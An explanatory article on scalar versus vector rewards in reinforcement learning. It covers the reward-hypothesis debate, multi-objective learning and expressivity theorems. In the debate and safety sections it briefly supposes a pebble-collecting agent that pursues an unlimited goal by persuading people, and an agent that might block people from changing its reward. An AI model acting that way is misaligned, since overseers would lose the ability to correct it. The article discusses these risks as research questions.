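# Scalar reward versus multidimensional internal signals in shaping agent motivation

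## What is a scalar reward, and what is the alternative?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for what it did, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robots and the language models behind chatbots this way.

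Most agents receive a scalar reward, a single number, even when their designers care about several things. In a smaller body of research, the agent receives a vector reward, with one number for each goal or criterion. A related idea is to have the agent compute internal signals, such as a hunger level, that shape what it learns or chooses. Researchers disagree about whether keeping these quantities separate makes an important difference.

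### How an agent learns from a reward

At each step, a learning agent observes its environment and acts, then receives a new observation and a reward from the environment. For AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, the reward was 0 on every move until the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Reward is enough*, 2021).

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can in total, which may mean accepting little at the next step. That total is the return. Designers usually count later reward for less, by multiplying it by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

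return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the eleventh step adds only about 0.35 to the return.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A value function is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from a situation, or from a particular action in that situation. Value functions let an agent learn from a reward that comes late. A position in the middle of a Go game earns no reward, but if games that pass through it tend to end in wins, its value is high, and the agent can shift its policy towards moves that lead there. Many training methods also use the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action did than a baseline average, to set the size and direction of each update.

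The same scheme applies to language models, where the action is a written response. Nobody can score millions of responses by hand, so people compare a sample of them, and a second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to score the rest. According to *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning from several kinds of feedback, the standard method reduces the comparisons to one number, which can blend distinct criteria. For example, an accurate but rude answer and a polite but wrong one might get the same score.

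### Several numbers, and an agent with two needs

A scalar reward function assigns one real number to each combination of a state, an action and the next state, while a vector reward function assigns *d* real numbers, one for each of *d* objectives. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives both definitions, which differ only in this respect. With a vector reward, the return and the value function are also vectors.

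Suppose an agent needs food and water and can spend the day at an orchard, a river or a marsh. The orchard yields 10 units of food and no water, the river yields 10 units of water and no food, and the marsh yields 4 units of each. Written as (food, water), the three returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4).

All three plans are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no available plan is better on one need without being worse on the other. For example, moving from the marsh to the orchard gains 6 units of food but loses 4 of water. A fourth plan worth (3, 3) would be eliminated because the marsh is better on both needs. Comparing vectors can therefore rule out bad plans, but it cannot determine which of the remaining three is best. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a partial ordering. A scalar reward avoids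 the problem because any two numbers can be compared.

Before an agent can choose between reward vectors, someone has to supply a rule that turns each vector into one number. Researchers call this rule a utility function or scalarisation function, and they call applying it scalarisation. The simplest such rule is a weighted sum.

### Where the numbers merge

The agent can follow only one plan on a given day, so somewhere between the raw signals and the action the numbers have to meet. They can merge:

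1. in the reward, before the agent learns anything;
2. in the value estimates or the advantages, during learning;
3. at the choice of action;
4. never, inside the agent: training produces a set of policies, and someone picks one later.

Designers commonly merge several objectives into one scalar reward. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The designer sets a large penalty for floods, a positive reward for power output and a negative reward for every step that leaves farmers short of water, then trains the agent and adjusts the numbers if its behaviour is unsatisfactory. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because it samples only a few of the possible weightings, so the result may be far from the best available. Doubling the reward for power, for instance, need not double the power. They also object that engineers end up settling a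 trade-off that belongs to a government or to the people around the lake. As a small piece of evidence, they cite two studies of a wet clutch, which a controller has to engage both quickly and smoothly. A single scalar reward gave acceptable results in the first study, and trying several utility functions in the second produced some better policies.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses a more complex rule to train a language model to generate scientific ideas. Each idea is scored on nine yes-or-no checklist items, five of which have priority, including grounding and feasibility. If an idea meets at least four of the five priority items, its reward is the number of priority items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it meets out of all nine. The rule is meant to produce a lexicographic order, which ranks by the first goal and uses later goals only to break ties. The published formula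 does not quite do this, because an idea that meets all five priority items scores 5 regardless of the other four, while an idea that meets only three priority items and all four others scores 7.

If a rule for combining rewards is not a weighted sum, it also matters when the rule is applied. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a non-linear utility function must be applied to the total returns, not to each step's reward. Suppose the marsh plan takes eight steps, alternating one unit of food with one of water, and the rule counts only the worse-supplied need. One need gets nothing at each step, so scoring the steps separately and adding the scores gives 0. Applying the rule to the day's totals gives 4.

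An agent that merges in the values learns a separate value function for each component and then combines the estimates to train its policy. For a weighted sum this changes nothing in principle. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) includes a short proof that, for a fixed policy, the weighted sum of the separate values equals the value of the weighted-sum reward:

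Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The proof relies on the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The designer gains a record of the parts. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it smashed a vase. With one value function, the robot could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451, whereas with separate estimates it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. An engineer could then see whether the robot had misjudged the risk to the dog or given it too much weight.

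Merging the parts only when the agent chooses an action keeps them separate for longer. In Q-decomposition, a method that Russell and Zimdars published in 2003 and that *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on, each sub-reward has its own value function. A central arbiter adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. If the learner for food calculated its values as though it controlled every later step, it would overrate paths that the arbiter will never follow. In one scheme that *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, each component therefore updates its estimate using the action with the highest combined value, even when it gives another action a higher value itself. When the arbiter only adds, this approach differs little from merging the values. The difference is larger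 when the arbiter follows another rule, such as a strict order of priority, which plain Q-decomposition does not support without changes to the rewards and values.

The remaining option is to keep the numbers separate and train many policies, each suited to a different trade-off. For the reservoir, a local council could compare the power, irrigation and flood risk under each policy and choose one after training. If its priorities change, the council can switch policies without retraining. *LEMUR* does this for continuous control, where an agent makes smoothly varying movements. It learns one reward model for each stream of human feedback and trains a set of policies on the resulting reward vector.

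Even so, "multi-objective" methods often use a single number too. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the main approaches to multiple rewards look for policies that are optimal for some scalar objective built from them. So the practical difference is often when the rewards are combined into one number and who can still change the rule for combining them.

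### The argument over whether one number is enough

The case for scalar reward starts with the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, put forward in the early 2000s. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", as quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The idea is so widespread that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three dogmas.

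In 2021, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, all at DeepMind, went further and proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that maximizing reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. In a footnote, they distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent every goal. Under the new hypothesis, an agent pursuing almost any single goal in a rich enough world would develop perception, language, social skill and the other abilities in the process.

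Silver and colleagues illustrate the idea with a deliberately trivial reward of +1 for each round pebble the agent collects. To collect many pebbles, an agent may need to recognise them, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, quarry new ones and eventually run a pebble-collecting company. They conclude that intelligence may not depend much on which reward the designer picks. They offer AlphaZero and a few other systems as practical support, but admit that these are far narrower than natural intelligence, and they give no guarantee about how fast such an agent would learn. They respond to the worry that one number is too poor a signal by arguing that the agent can also learn from everything it observes, and that its own value estimates supply richer secondary signals. They regard multi-objective learning as a solution for special cases.

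Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors replied. Nine of the twelve had also worked on the guide by Hayes and colleagues, so they already had a position. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that one number is enough for some abilities, including imitation, but objects to what that number leaves out.

Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues first reply that no set of weights will select Pareto-optimal solutions that lie where the curve of best trade-offs bends inwards. They also argue that some preferences, such as a lexicographic order, have no scalar representation at all. The first point is a real problem for weighted sums, but it does not by itself show that every scalar reward fails, because a designer may use some other rule. How much other rules can recover has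 to be settled by proof.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a vector lets an agent adapt faster when goals change. An agent that has learned about food and water separately already knows how much of each a plan yields, so if water suddenly matters more, it can change its behaviour almost at once. An agent that has seen only the combined number has no basis for doing so. This advantage is plausible, but it covers only new trade-offs among the signals the agent already tracks. If the agent turns out to need shelter as well, a record of food and water will not help much. Vamplew and colleagues allow for this in their plan for reviewing deployed systems, where discovering a new objective is a reason to change the system itself.

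Vamplew and colleagues object most strongly on grounds of safety. They find the pebble collector strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. An agent that can found companies and persuade people, and whose only goal is an ever larger pile of pebbles, is dangerous because it is competent. Silver and colleagues offered the example as evidence about abilities, and it can be good evidence of those even if nobody should build such an agent. But the agent's goal is both single and unlimited, so the example doesn't show which feature makes it dangerous. An agent with two unlimited goals might be no safer. Vamplew and colleagues mention satisficing, which means aiming for "good enough", as another remedy that safety researchers have proposed. They also concede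 that a multi-objective design would not guarantee a manageable superhuman system.

Researchers also disagree about which framework is more general. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also cover scalars, but the reverse does not hold. That is true, but an agent with a vector reward still needs a rule for acting on it, and their argument doesn't include one.

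### A reward made from many measurements

Silver and Sutton, who both worked on the pebble paper, returned to the choice of reward four years later in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own long-running interaction with the world, and less from human writing and ratings. They want rewards to come from measured consequences, and list dozens of candidates, including cost, hunger, exam results, profit and energy consumption. They acknowledge that pursuing one such signal does not seem likely to produce an AI that users can steer.

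Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and "outputs a scalar reward". If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the network, which gradually gets better at choosing and combining signals. They call this a two-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it.

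So the design still combines everything into one number, arguably twice. The reward merges the measurements, and according to a footnote, one may treat the human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective. Since 2021, the merging rule has become learned and adjustable by the user, which partly answers the complaint that engineers fix the trade-offs in advance. But by Vamplew and colleagues' reasoning, an agent that learned only from the merged number would have to relearn its values each time the rule changed.

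Silver and Sutton also suggest that, in the paperclip case, people could modify the reward function at the first signs of human concern, before paperclip production consumes the Earth's resources, much as managers revise a target when they see staff gaming it. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. The remedy works only if people notice in time and the agent does not block the change.

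### Three separate questions

Much of this exchange is hard to judge because the two sides are often answering different questions. One question is whether any reward exists for which the best policy is the behaviour the designer wants. This is a mathematical question about what a signal can express, and the answer does not depend on how the agent learns. The objection about weighted sums is about this question.

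A vector of rewards can help an agent learn better even when it expresses nothing that a single reward couldn't. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) notes that, in theory, one reward function can always reproduce a weighted sum of several rewards. In practice, the multi-objective version often performs better, because people find it easier to specify several narrow rewards than one that covers everything. Vamplew and colleagues likewise cite work in which splitting a main reward into several correlated ones helped an agent learn.

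The trained agent also comes to want something, in the sense that it steers towards it in situations that training never covered. Suppose engineers train the pebble collector on a beach where every small grey object is a round pebble, and a counter on its casing goes up by one each time it picks one up. It might learn to steer towards round pebbles, small grey objects, or whatever raises the counter, which is a simple form of reward-seeking. All three would earn full reward on that beach. A second counter, say for the goodwill of other people using the beach, would carry more information about what the engineers intended, but the agent could still learn to steer towards raising both counters.

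## Which goals can a single reward number express?

A single reward number can always express the goal of following one particular policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that the agent always takes the same action in the same situation. The designer can set the reward at 0 when the agent takes the action the policy specifies, and at −1 otherwise. The highest possible return is then 0, and the agent earns it only by following the policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) give this construction in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. It needs only a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on the earlier history.

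Even the marsh from the food-and-water example passes this test, because a designer who has already chosen the marsh can reward the agent for going there. However, no weighted sum of food and water gives the marsh the highest score. If the weights add up to 1, either the orchard or the river scores at least 5, while the marsh scores 4.

Skalse and Abate regard this result as rather trivial, because the designer has to know the right action in every situation, which leaves the agent little to learn. They therefore use a stricter test, under which a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all policies in the right order. In a complex problem such as robotics, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to be higher for the better of the imperfect policies that training does find. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani,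 Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal and adopts the same test for much the same reason.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal square and a square that is on fire. The agent's trip ends when it enters either. If the designer specifies only the best policy, which is to reach the goal quickly, that doesn't determine whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. The 0 and −1 reward wrongly ranks standing still as worse, because an agent that stands still loses a point at every step, while one that walks into the fire loses only a few points for wrong turns before its trip ends.

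This is a good reason to want a reward that ranks bad policies sensibly, but it doesn't quite justify demanding a perfect ranking. Under the strict test, a reward fails if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the two are almost equally good or no training run would produce them. Skalse and Abate's impossibility results rule out an exact match, but a near match may often be good enough, and they leave open how much an agent would lose by training on the closest available scalar reward.

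### Lists of acceptable policies

Some goals also fail a looser test, in which a designer lists several acceptable policies and wants a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. Abel and colleagues give the example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which allows four policies. No Markov reward picks out exactly those four. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both best moves in every square, so a policy that mixes them is optimal as well. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a fully known, finite environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When they ran it on random lists in small environments, in nearly every setting some lists had no suitable reward. The failures became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike.

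Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that a vector reward with a minimum return for each component can pick out any list of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. In Miura's example, an agent alternates between two situations, has two actions in each, and should use each action in exactly one situation. The second action earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the minimum returns are 2 and −8. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, an agent that never uses the second action gets a return of 0 on the first reward, and one that always uses it gets −10 on the second, so each misses a minimum. Using it in one situation gives returns of roughly 5 and −5, which meet both minimums.

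However, the second reward in this case is the first with its sign reversed, so it adds no information. A single reward would express the same goal if the designer accepted any policy with a return between 2 and 8. The extra expressiveness comes from the rule for judging returns.

### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues take a more general approach in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They state five conditions, or axioms, that a goal must meet for a scalar reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are records of what an agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. The first four axioms come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

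Completeness means that, for any two gambles, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it, but a judge who cannot rank justice against mercy, and does not consider them equally good, violates it.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup can never settle on a meal, because the diner would always rather have another one.

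Independence concerns gambles that share a possible result. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin flip that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The two gambles differ only on heads, so the chocolate should not affect your choice.

Continuity means there is always a break-even point. Suppose you like apples best, then bananas, then chocolate. For some coin, perhaps a heavily biased one, flipping it to decide between an apple and chocolate should be exactly as good as getting a banana for certain. A person with a deadly chocolate allergy might deny that such a coin exists.

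Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal indifference, which covers what happens when the same event comes before two different histories. They state it purely in terms of preferences between gambles, but it is easier to read with numbers. If u measures how good a history is, *t* is the event, and A and B are two ways things could continue, then

u(*t*, then A) − u(*t*, then B) = γ(*t*) × [u(A) − u(B)]

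The factor γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on *t*, so putting *t* first can shrink or remove the difference between A and B but cannot reverse it. Someone who generally prefers soup to salad but wants salad for dinner after soup for lunch violates this condition.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that the better gamble always has the higher expected value of u, where

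u(*t*, then *h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*) × u(*h*)

for any event *t* and any later history *h*. This is the usual return, except that the discount may vary from one step to another. A goal that needs a varying discount would not fit the more common set-up, in which γ is a constant.

So the reward hypothesis is true of only some goals, and the disagreement is then about the conditions. Psychologists have found many ways that people's choices violate the rules of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is separate from the goals they are pursuing. This reply is fair when the violation looks like a mistake, as circular preferences usually do. It is less convincing for the fifth condition, because wanting a change from soup is not irrational.

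### What memory can repair

If a goal meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, a single reward number can still express it, provided that the reward may depend on the whole history. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, there is a utility u for every history such that the better gamble always has the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for each step as the change in this utility:

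reward for step *t* after history *h* = u(*h*, then *t*) − u(*h*)

The sum of these rewards is the utility of the final history minus a constant, because the intermediate utilities cancel. Maximising the expected sum is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

For the diner, this means a larger reward for salad if lunch was soup. For the agent on the grid, the reward could record the direction of the first move and subtract a point for any later move in a different direction. A Markov reward cannot express either goal because it has no memory. Adding a second Markov reward might help with some such goals, as in Miura's example, but it is not the only solution.

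Bowling and colleagues note that a reward that depends on history may require a complete record of the past, which a limited agent or observer may be unable to keep. Abel and colleagues add that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that it may not be reasonable to learn from such a reward. But many goals need only a little memory. The grid reward, for example, requires storing only one direction, however long the trip lasts.

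### Why only weighted sums rank every policy

Skalse and Abate apply their strict test to agents with several objectives. They consider a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on several Markov rewards. They prove that a single scalar Markov reward can produce the same ranking, in the same environment and with the same discount, only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also produces it.

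The proof represents each policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. The expected return of any Markov reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. The original returns, and the return of any scalar reward that might replace them, are therefore all linear functions of the same counts. If the replacement's return depends only on the original returns, it must be a weighted sum of them.

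The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. If a group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member's expected utility is the same under both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, objectives take the place of people, and complete runs of the agent take the place of outcomes. Their theorem is not just a special case of Harsanyi's, because he assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every possible gamble over them. A learning agent may face infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles over those runs.

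Because of this likeness, one can also read the theorem as an argument for weighted sums. A designer who cares only about the expected return on each objective, and who accepts all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, is committed to some set of weights. To avoid the weights, the designer has to care about something other than those expected returns or reject at least one of the conditions.

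Skalse and Abate work through four common rules and find that each defeats a scalar Markov reward except in special cases. Here are the rules as they would apply to an agent that needs food and water:

| Rule | Example | When a scalar Markov reward still works |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | Get as much water as possible, and use food only to break ties | One of the rewards never varies, or the two rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders |
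| Max-min | Get as much as possible of whichever need is worse supplied | The same need is the worse-supplied one under every policy |
| Threshold count | Bring as many needs as possible up to 5 units | No choice of policy affects whether a need reaches its threshold |
| Constraint | Get as much food as possible while getting at least 3 units of water | The two rewards rank policies identically, every policy meets the constraint, or no policy exceeds it |

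A weighted sum cannot fully express the constraint. Suppose the agent needs 3 units of water on average and can choose at random between the orchard, the river and the marsh. Its best plan is to visit the orchard 70% of the time and the river 30% of the time, which gives (7, 3). But under a weighted sum, the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts. The mixture therefore can't score higher than both the orchard and the river, so no weights make it the only best plan.

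Designers can still train agents on these goals with algorithms that keep the rewards separate. The theorem only rules out replacing them with one Markov reward that gives the same ranking.

### Averaging before or after judging

When outcomes depend on chance, a rule such as max-min can mean two things. An agent can work out its average food and average water and take the lower figure, or it can take the lower figure for each possible day and average those. Subramani and colleagues distinguish the first method, the utility of the averages, from the second, the average of the utilities.

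Compare the marsh with a coin flip between the orchard and the river:

| Plan | Average (food, water) | Worse of the two averages | Average of the worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin flip scores higher on the first measure, with 5 against 4. On the second it scores 0 against 4, because the agent spends the day without food or without water whichever way the coin lands.

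A single reward with memory can express the second ranking. At each step, the reward is the increase in the lower of the two running totals, food and water. In the eight-step marsh plan, which alternates food and water, the first unit of food gives a reward of 0 because the water total is still 0. The first unit of water then raises the lower total from 0 to 1, giving a reward of 1. This happens four times, for a return of 4. At the orchard or the river, one total stays at 0 all day, so the return is 0. The reward needs to remember only how far one total is ahead of the other. Subramani and colleagues prove more generally that rules which judge each run before averaging can express exactly the same rankings as functions that assign one number to each complete run.

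The first ranking violates independence, because mixing the same alternative into two plans can reverse its preference between them. It scores each plan by the worse of the two averages, so the marsh beats the orchard by 4 to 0. If each plan is mixed with an equal chance of going to the river, the orchard and river average (5, 5), which scores 5, while the marsh and river average (2, 7), which scores 2. Even a reward that depends on the history of the day cannot reproduce this ranking, because the expected total of such a reward always satisfies independence.

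Each plan still has a single score of 5 or 4, so one number per policy is enough to express this ranking. However, that number is not an expected sum of rewards.

Whether the ranking is sensible depends on how long the agent lives. If it lives for one day, the coin flip always leaves one need unmet, so the score of 5 is misleading. If it can store food and water for many days, the coin flip is better. But the second measure also ranks the coin flip higher once the agent applies it to the whole period. Over 100 days, repeated coin flips leave the worse-supplied need with about 460 units on average, compared with 400 from the marsh. In this case, the apparent need to break independence came from judging the outcome over too short a time.

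Fairness between people is a harder case. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may be indifferent about which child goes, but prefer flipping a coin to choosing one. This preference violates independence if the outcome consists only of who got the ticket. A defender of the condition can reply that winning the ticket in a fair draw is a different outcome from being given it by the parent's choice. A reward with memory could then assign value to the draw itself, but its designer would have to think of including it.

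### Risk and possibility

Cautious goals are also hard to express with Markov rewards. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5, because the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the amount grows, such as the logarithm of a person's wealth. Skalse and Abate show that a designer cannot build this into a Markov reward if γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. This is because if two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

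The reason is again the lack of memory. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already collected. In some environments, such as those with a tree shape, only one route leads to each situation, so the current situation is enough to identify the past. Elsewhere, the designer generally has to add the relevant history to the agent's description of the situation. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself, with a heavy penalty on variance. Its best plan is to choose the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if its description of the situation includes the first number.

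Adding that record makes the best plan expressible, but not every ranking based on variance. Variance depends on the average return and the average squared return, so a variance penalty is a utility of averages and can violate independence in the same way as the coin-flip ranking.

Skalse and Abate also introduce modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is "You should always be able to return to the start." The agent doesn't have to go back, but it must not enter a place from which it couldn't. In any one known environment, a designer can write an ordinary reward for this task by penalizing every situation from which there is no way back. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment, because changing the environment changes what is possible. Abel and colleagues found a related problem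 with tasks defined as lists of acceptable policies. Each of several environments may have a suitable reward even though no single reward suits them all.

Such a goal could be useful for an agent that trains in a simulation and then works in the real world, where a dangerous situation may be closer than it was in the simulation. But a vector of ordinary rewards would have the same problem. The designer needs a reward that takes into account how the environment works, and that reward can be a single number.

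### Outcomes that nothing can outweigh

Continuity is the condition most closely tied to having one number. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without it, preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence still give every outcome a utility, but the utility may be a vector. The designer then compares expected vectors lexicographically, using later components only to break ties. So for a designer who keeps the other three conditions, strict priorities are the only kind of goal that a single utility number cannot express.

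Hausner's theorem does not specify how many components the vector needs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a case that needs two. Its "Safety First" axiom describes an outcome so bad that any gamble with even the slightest chance of it is worse than every gamble without it.

The person with the chocolate allergy shows how this breaks continuity. If chocolate would kill them, any chance of getting it makes a gamble between an apple and chocolate worse than a banana. With no chance of chocolate, the gamble is an apple, which is better than a banana. So no probability of chocolate makes the gamble and the banana equally good.

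Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a two-part utility can represent such preferences if preferences among the safe outcomes still satisfy continuity. The unsafe outcome has the utility (−1, 0), and each safe outcome has the utility (0, v), where v is its ordinary value. The expected first component is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, so an agent compares risks first and considers ordinary value only when the risks are exactly equal. They extend the result to agents that act over many steps, assuming that past events do not change preferences about the future.

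Memory does not help with some lexicographic orders. Subramani and colleagues point out that no way of assigning each policy a single real number can reproduce these orders, even if the numbers aren't sums of rewards.

Shakerinava and colleagues show that, given suitable discounting, strict priorities always allow a deterministic, stationary policy that is best from every starting point. Ordinary scalar rewards share this property, but constraints may not, as with the 70% and 30% mixture. The researchers attribute the difference to constraints being able to violate both independence and continuity, while strict priorities violate only continuity.

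But probably no one should hold a Safety First preference. People who drive to restaurants accept a tiny extra risk of death for a better dinner. A Safety First agent would give up any number of good dinners to make a one-in-a-billion risk very slightly smaller. In a complicated environment, two plans will almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the second component would hardly ever matter. A learning agent also has to estimate the risks, and small errors in its estimates could determine which plan it chooses. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that these goals suit only cases that allow no trade-off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

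The preference is more reasonable when the agent can avoid the danger completely. In one example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent has to reach a target without crossing an unsafe area. Many routes carry no risk, so they tie on the first component and the agent can take the shortest of them. With a moderate penalty for time in the unsafe area, the agent might cross it instead. A constraint that allows no risk would give the same route as the strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest keeping an AI system inside a sandbox as a possible use, and a rule that an agent must accept shutdown could take the same form.

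In many other cases, a large penalty in a single reward approximates strict priority for avoiding disaster well enough. Suppose ordinary outcomes are worth between 0 and 10, and a disaster is worth −1,000,000. The safer of two plans then always scores higher if their risks of disaster differ by more than one in 100,000. When the difference is smaller, the riskier plan can score higher if its ordinary outcomes are better, which is nearer to how most people treat small risks. In a finite environment, a large enough penalty reproduces the strict priority exactly among deterministic, stationary policies, because there are finitely many of them and so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk. The designer would need to know the environment well to work out how large that penalty must be.

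## How does an agent learn from a vector of rewards?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps several rewards separate while the agent learns. Many of its methods are ordinary algorithms with two changes. Hayes and colleagues describe these changes for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each situation. First, the agent stores each estimate as a vector. Second, it needs a rule for deciding which vector is best.

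Ordinary Q-learning corrects one estimate after every step. If the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward r and arrives in situation *s′*, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *a′* is the action with the highest estimate in the new situation, γ is the discount factor, and α is a small number that sets how far the estimate moves. In the vector version, r and Q are vectors, and *a′* is the action whose vector scores highest under the rule. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) uses this update with a weighted sum as the rule.

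Say the agent gathers 1 unit of food and no water, then chooses between two paths that it expects to yield (6, 2) and (2, 5) in food and water. With equal weights the paths score 4 and 3.5, so the agent plans to take the first. With γ at 0.9, its estimate moves towards (1, 0) + 0.9 × (6, 2) = (6.4, 1.8). If water counts four times as much as food, the second path scores higher and the estimate moves towards (2.8, 4.5). The weights affect which path the agent plans to take, but the estimates are still in units of food and water.

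No path yields (6, 5), so the agent should not take the best food figure and the best water figure from different paths. Abels and colleagues tried a method that learns the best values for each objective separately and combines them only when the agent acts. It performed poorly, and they explain that it can work only when one objective outweighs all the others.

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. In the multi-objective version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, the agent calculates one advantage for each objective, then updates its policy using their weighted sum, which is a single number (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026, *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*).

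### Why weighted sums miss the marsh

The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal policies, or of their value vectors. If the agent can choose only among three fixed plans, the front consists of the orchard at (10, 0), the river at (0, 10) and the marsh at (4, 4). A graph is the easiest way to see why no weights select the marsh.

With food on one axis and water on the other, food and water add up to 10 everywhere on the straight line from the orchard to the river. The marsh adds up to only 8, so it lies inside the line, and a weighted sum never picks it because weighted sums can only pick plans on the outer edge. If the marsh yielded (6, 6), it would lie outside the line, and equal weights would give it 6 against 5 for the others. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, uses this second case, scaled down to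 (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), as an example of a compromise that equal weights find. Weighted sums can therefore find compromises that beat a mixture of the extremes.

The marsh fails that test because flipping a coin between the orchard and the river yields (5, 5) on average, which is better than the marsh on both needs. If only averages matter and the agent may randomise, the marsh is no longer Pareto-optimal, and the weighted sum doesn't exclude any Pareto-optimal choice. Hayes and colleagues define a convex coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best one for every weighting. They cite a 2009 proof that this result holds generally, since mixing the policies in such a set is enough to build the whole Pareto front. Alternating between orchard days and river days gives the same average as the coin, so the agent may not need to randomise.

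The objection to weighted sums therefore depends on the application. It applies when every single day has to go well, or when randomising is unacceptable. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a randomly chosen medicine. By contrast, *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the front usually bulges outwards in continuous robot control, so weighted sums miss little there.

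Even when a mixture of policies is best, no weighting of the rewards makes it score higher than both of the policies in it, so someone has to add the mixing after training.

### Learning with a non-linear rule

A designer who wants the agent to choose the marsh can replace the weighted sum with a rule that scores each plan by whichever need it meets less well. This rule works for a single choice among the three plans but can fail over several steps.

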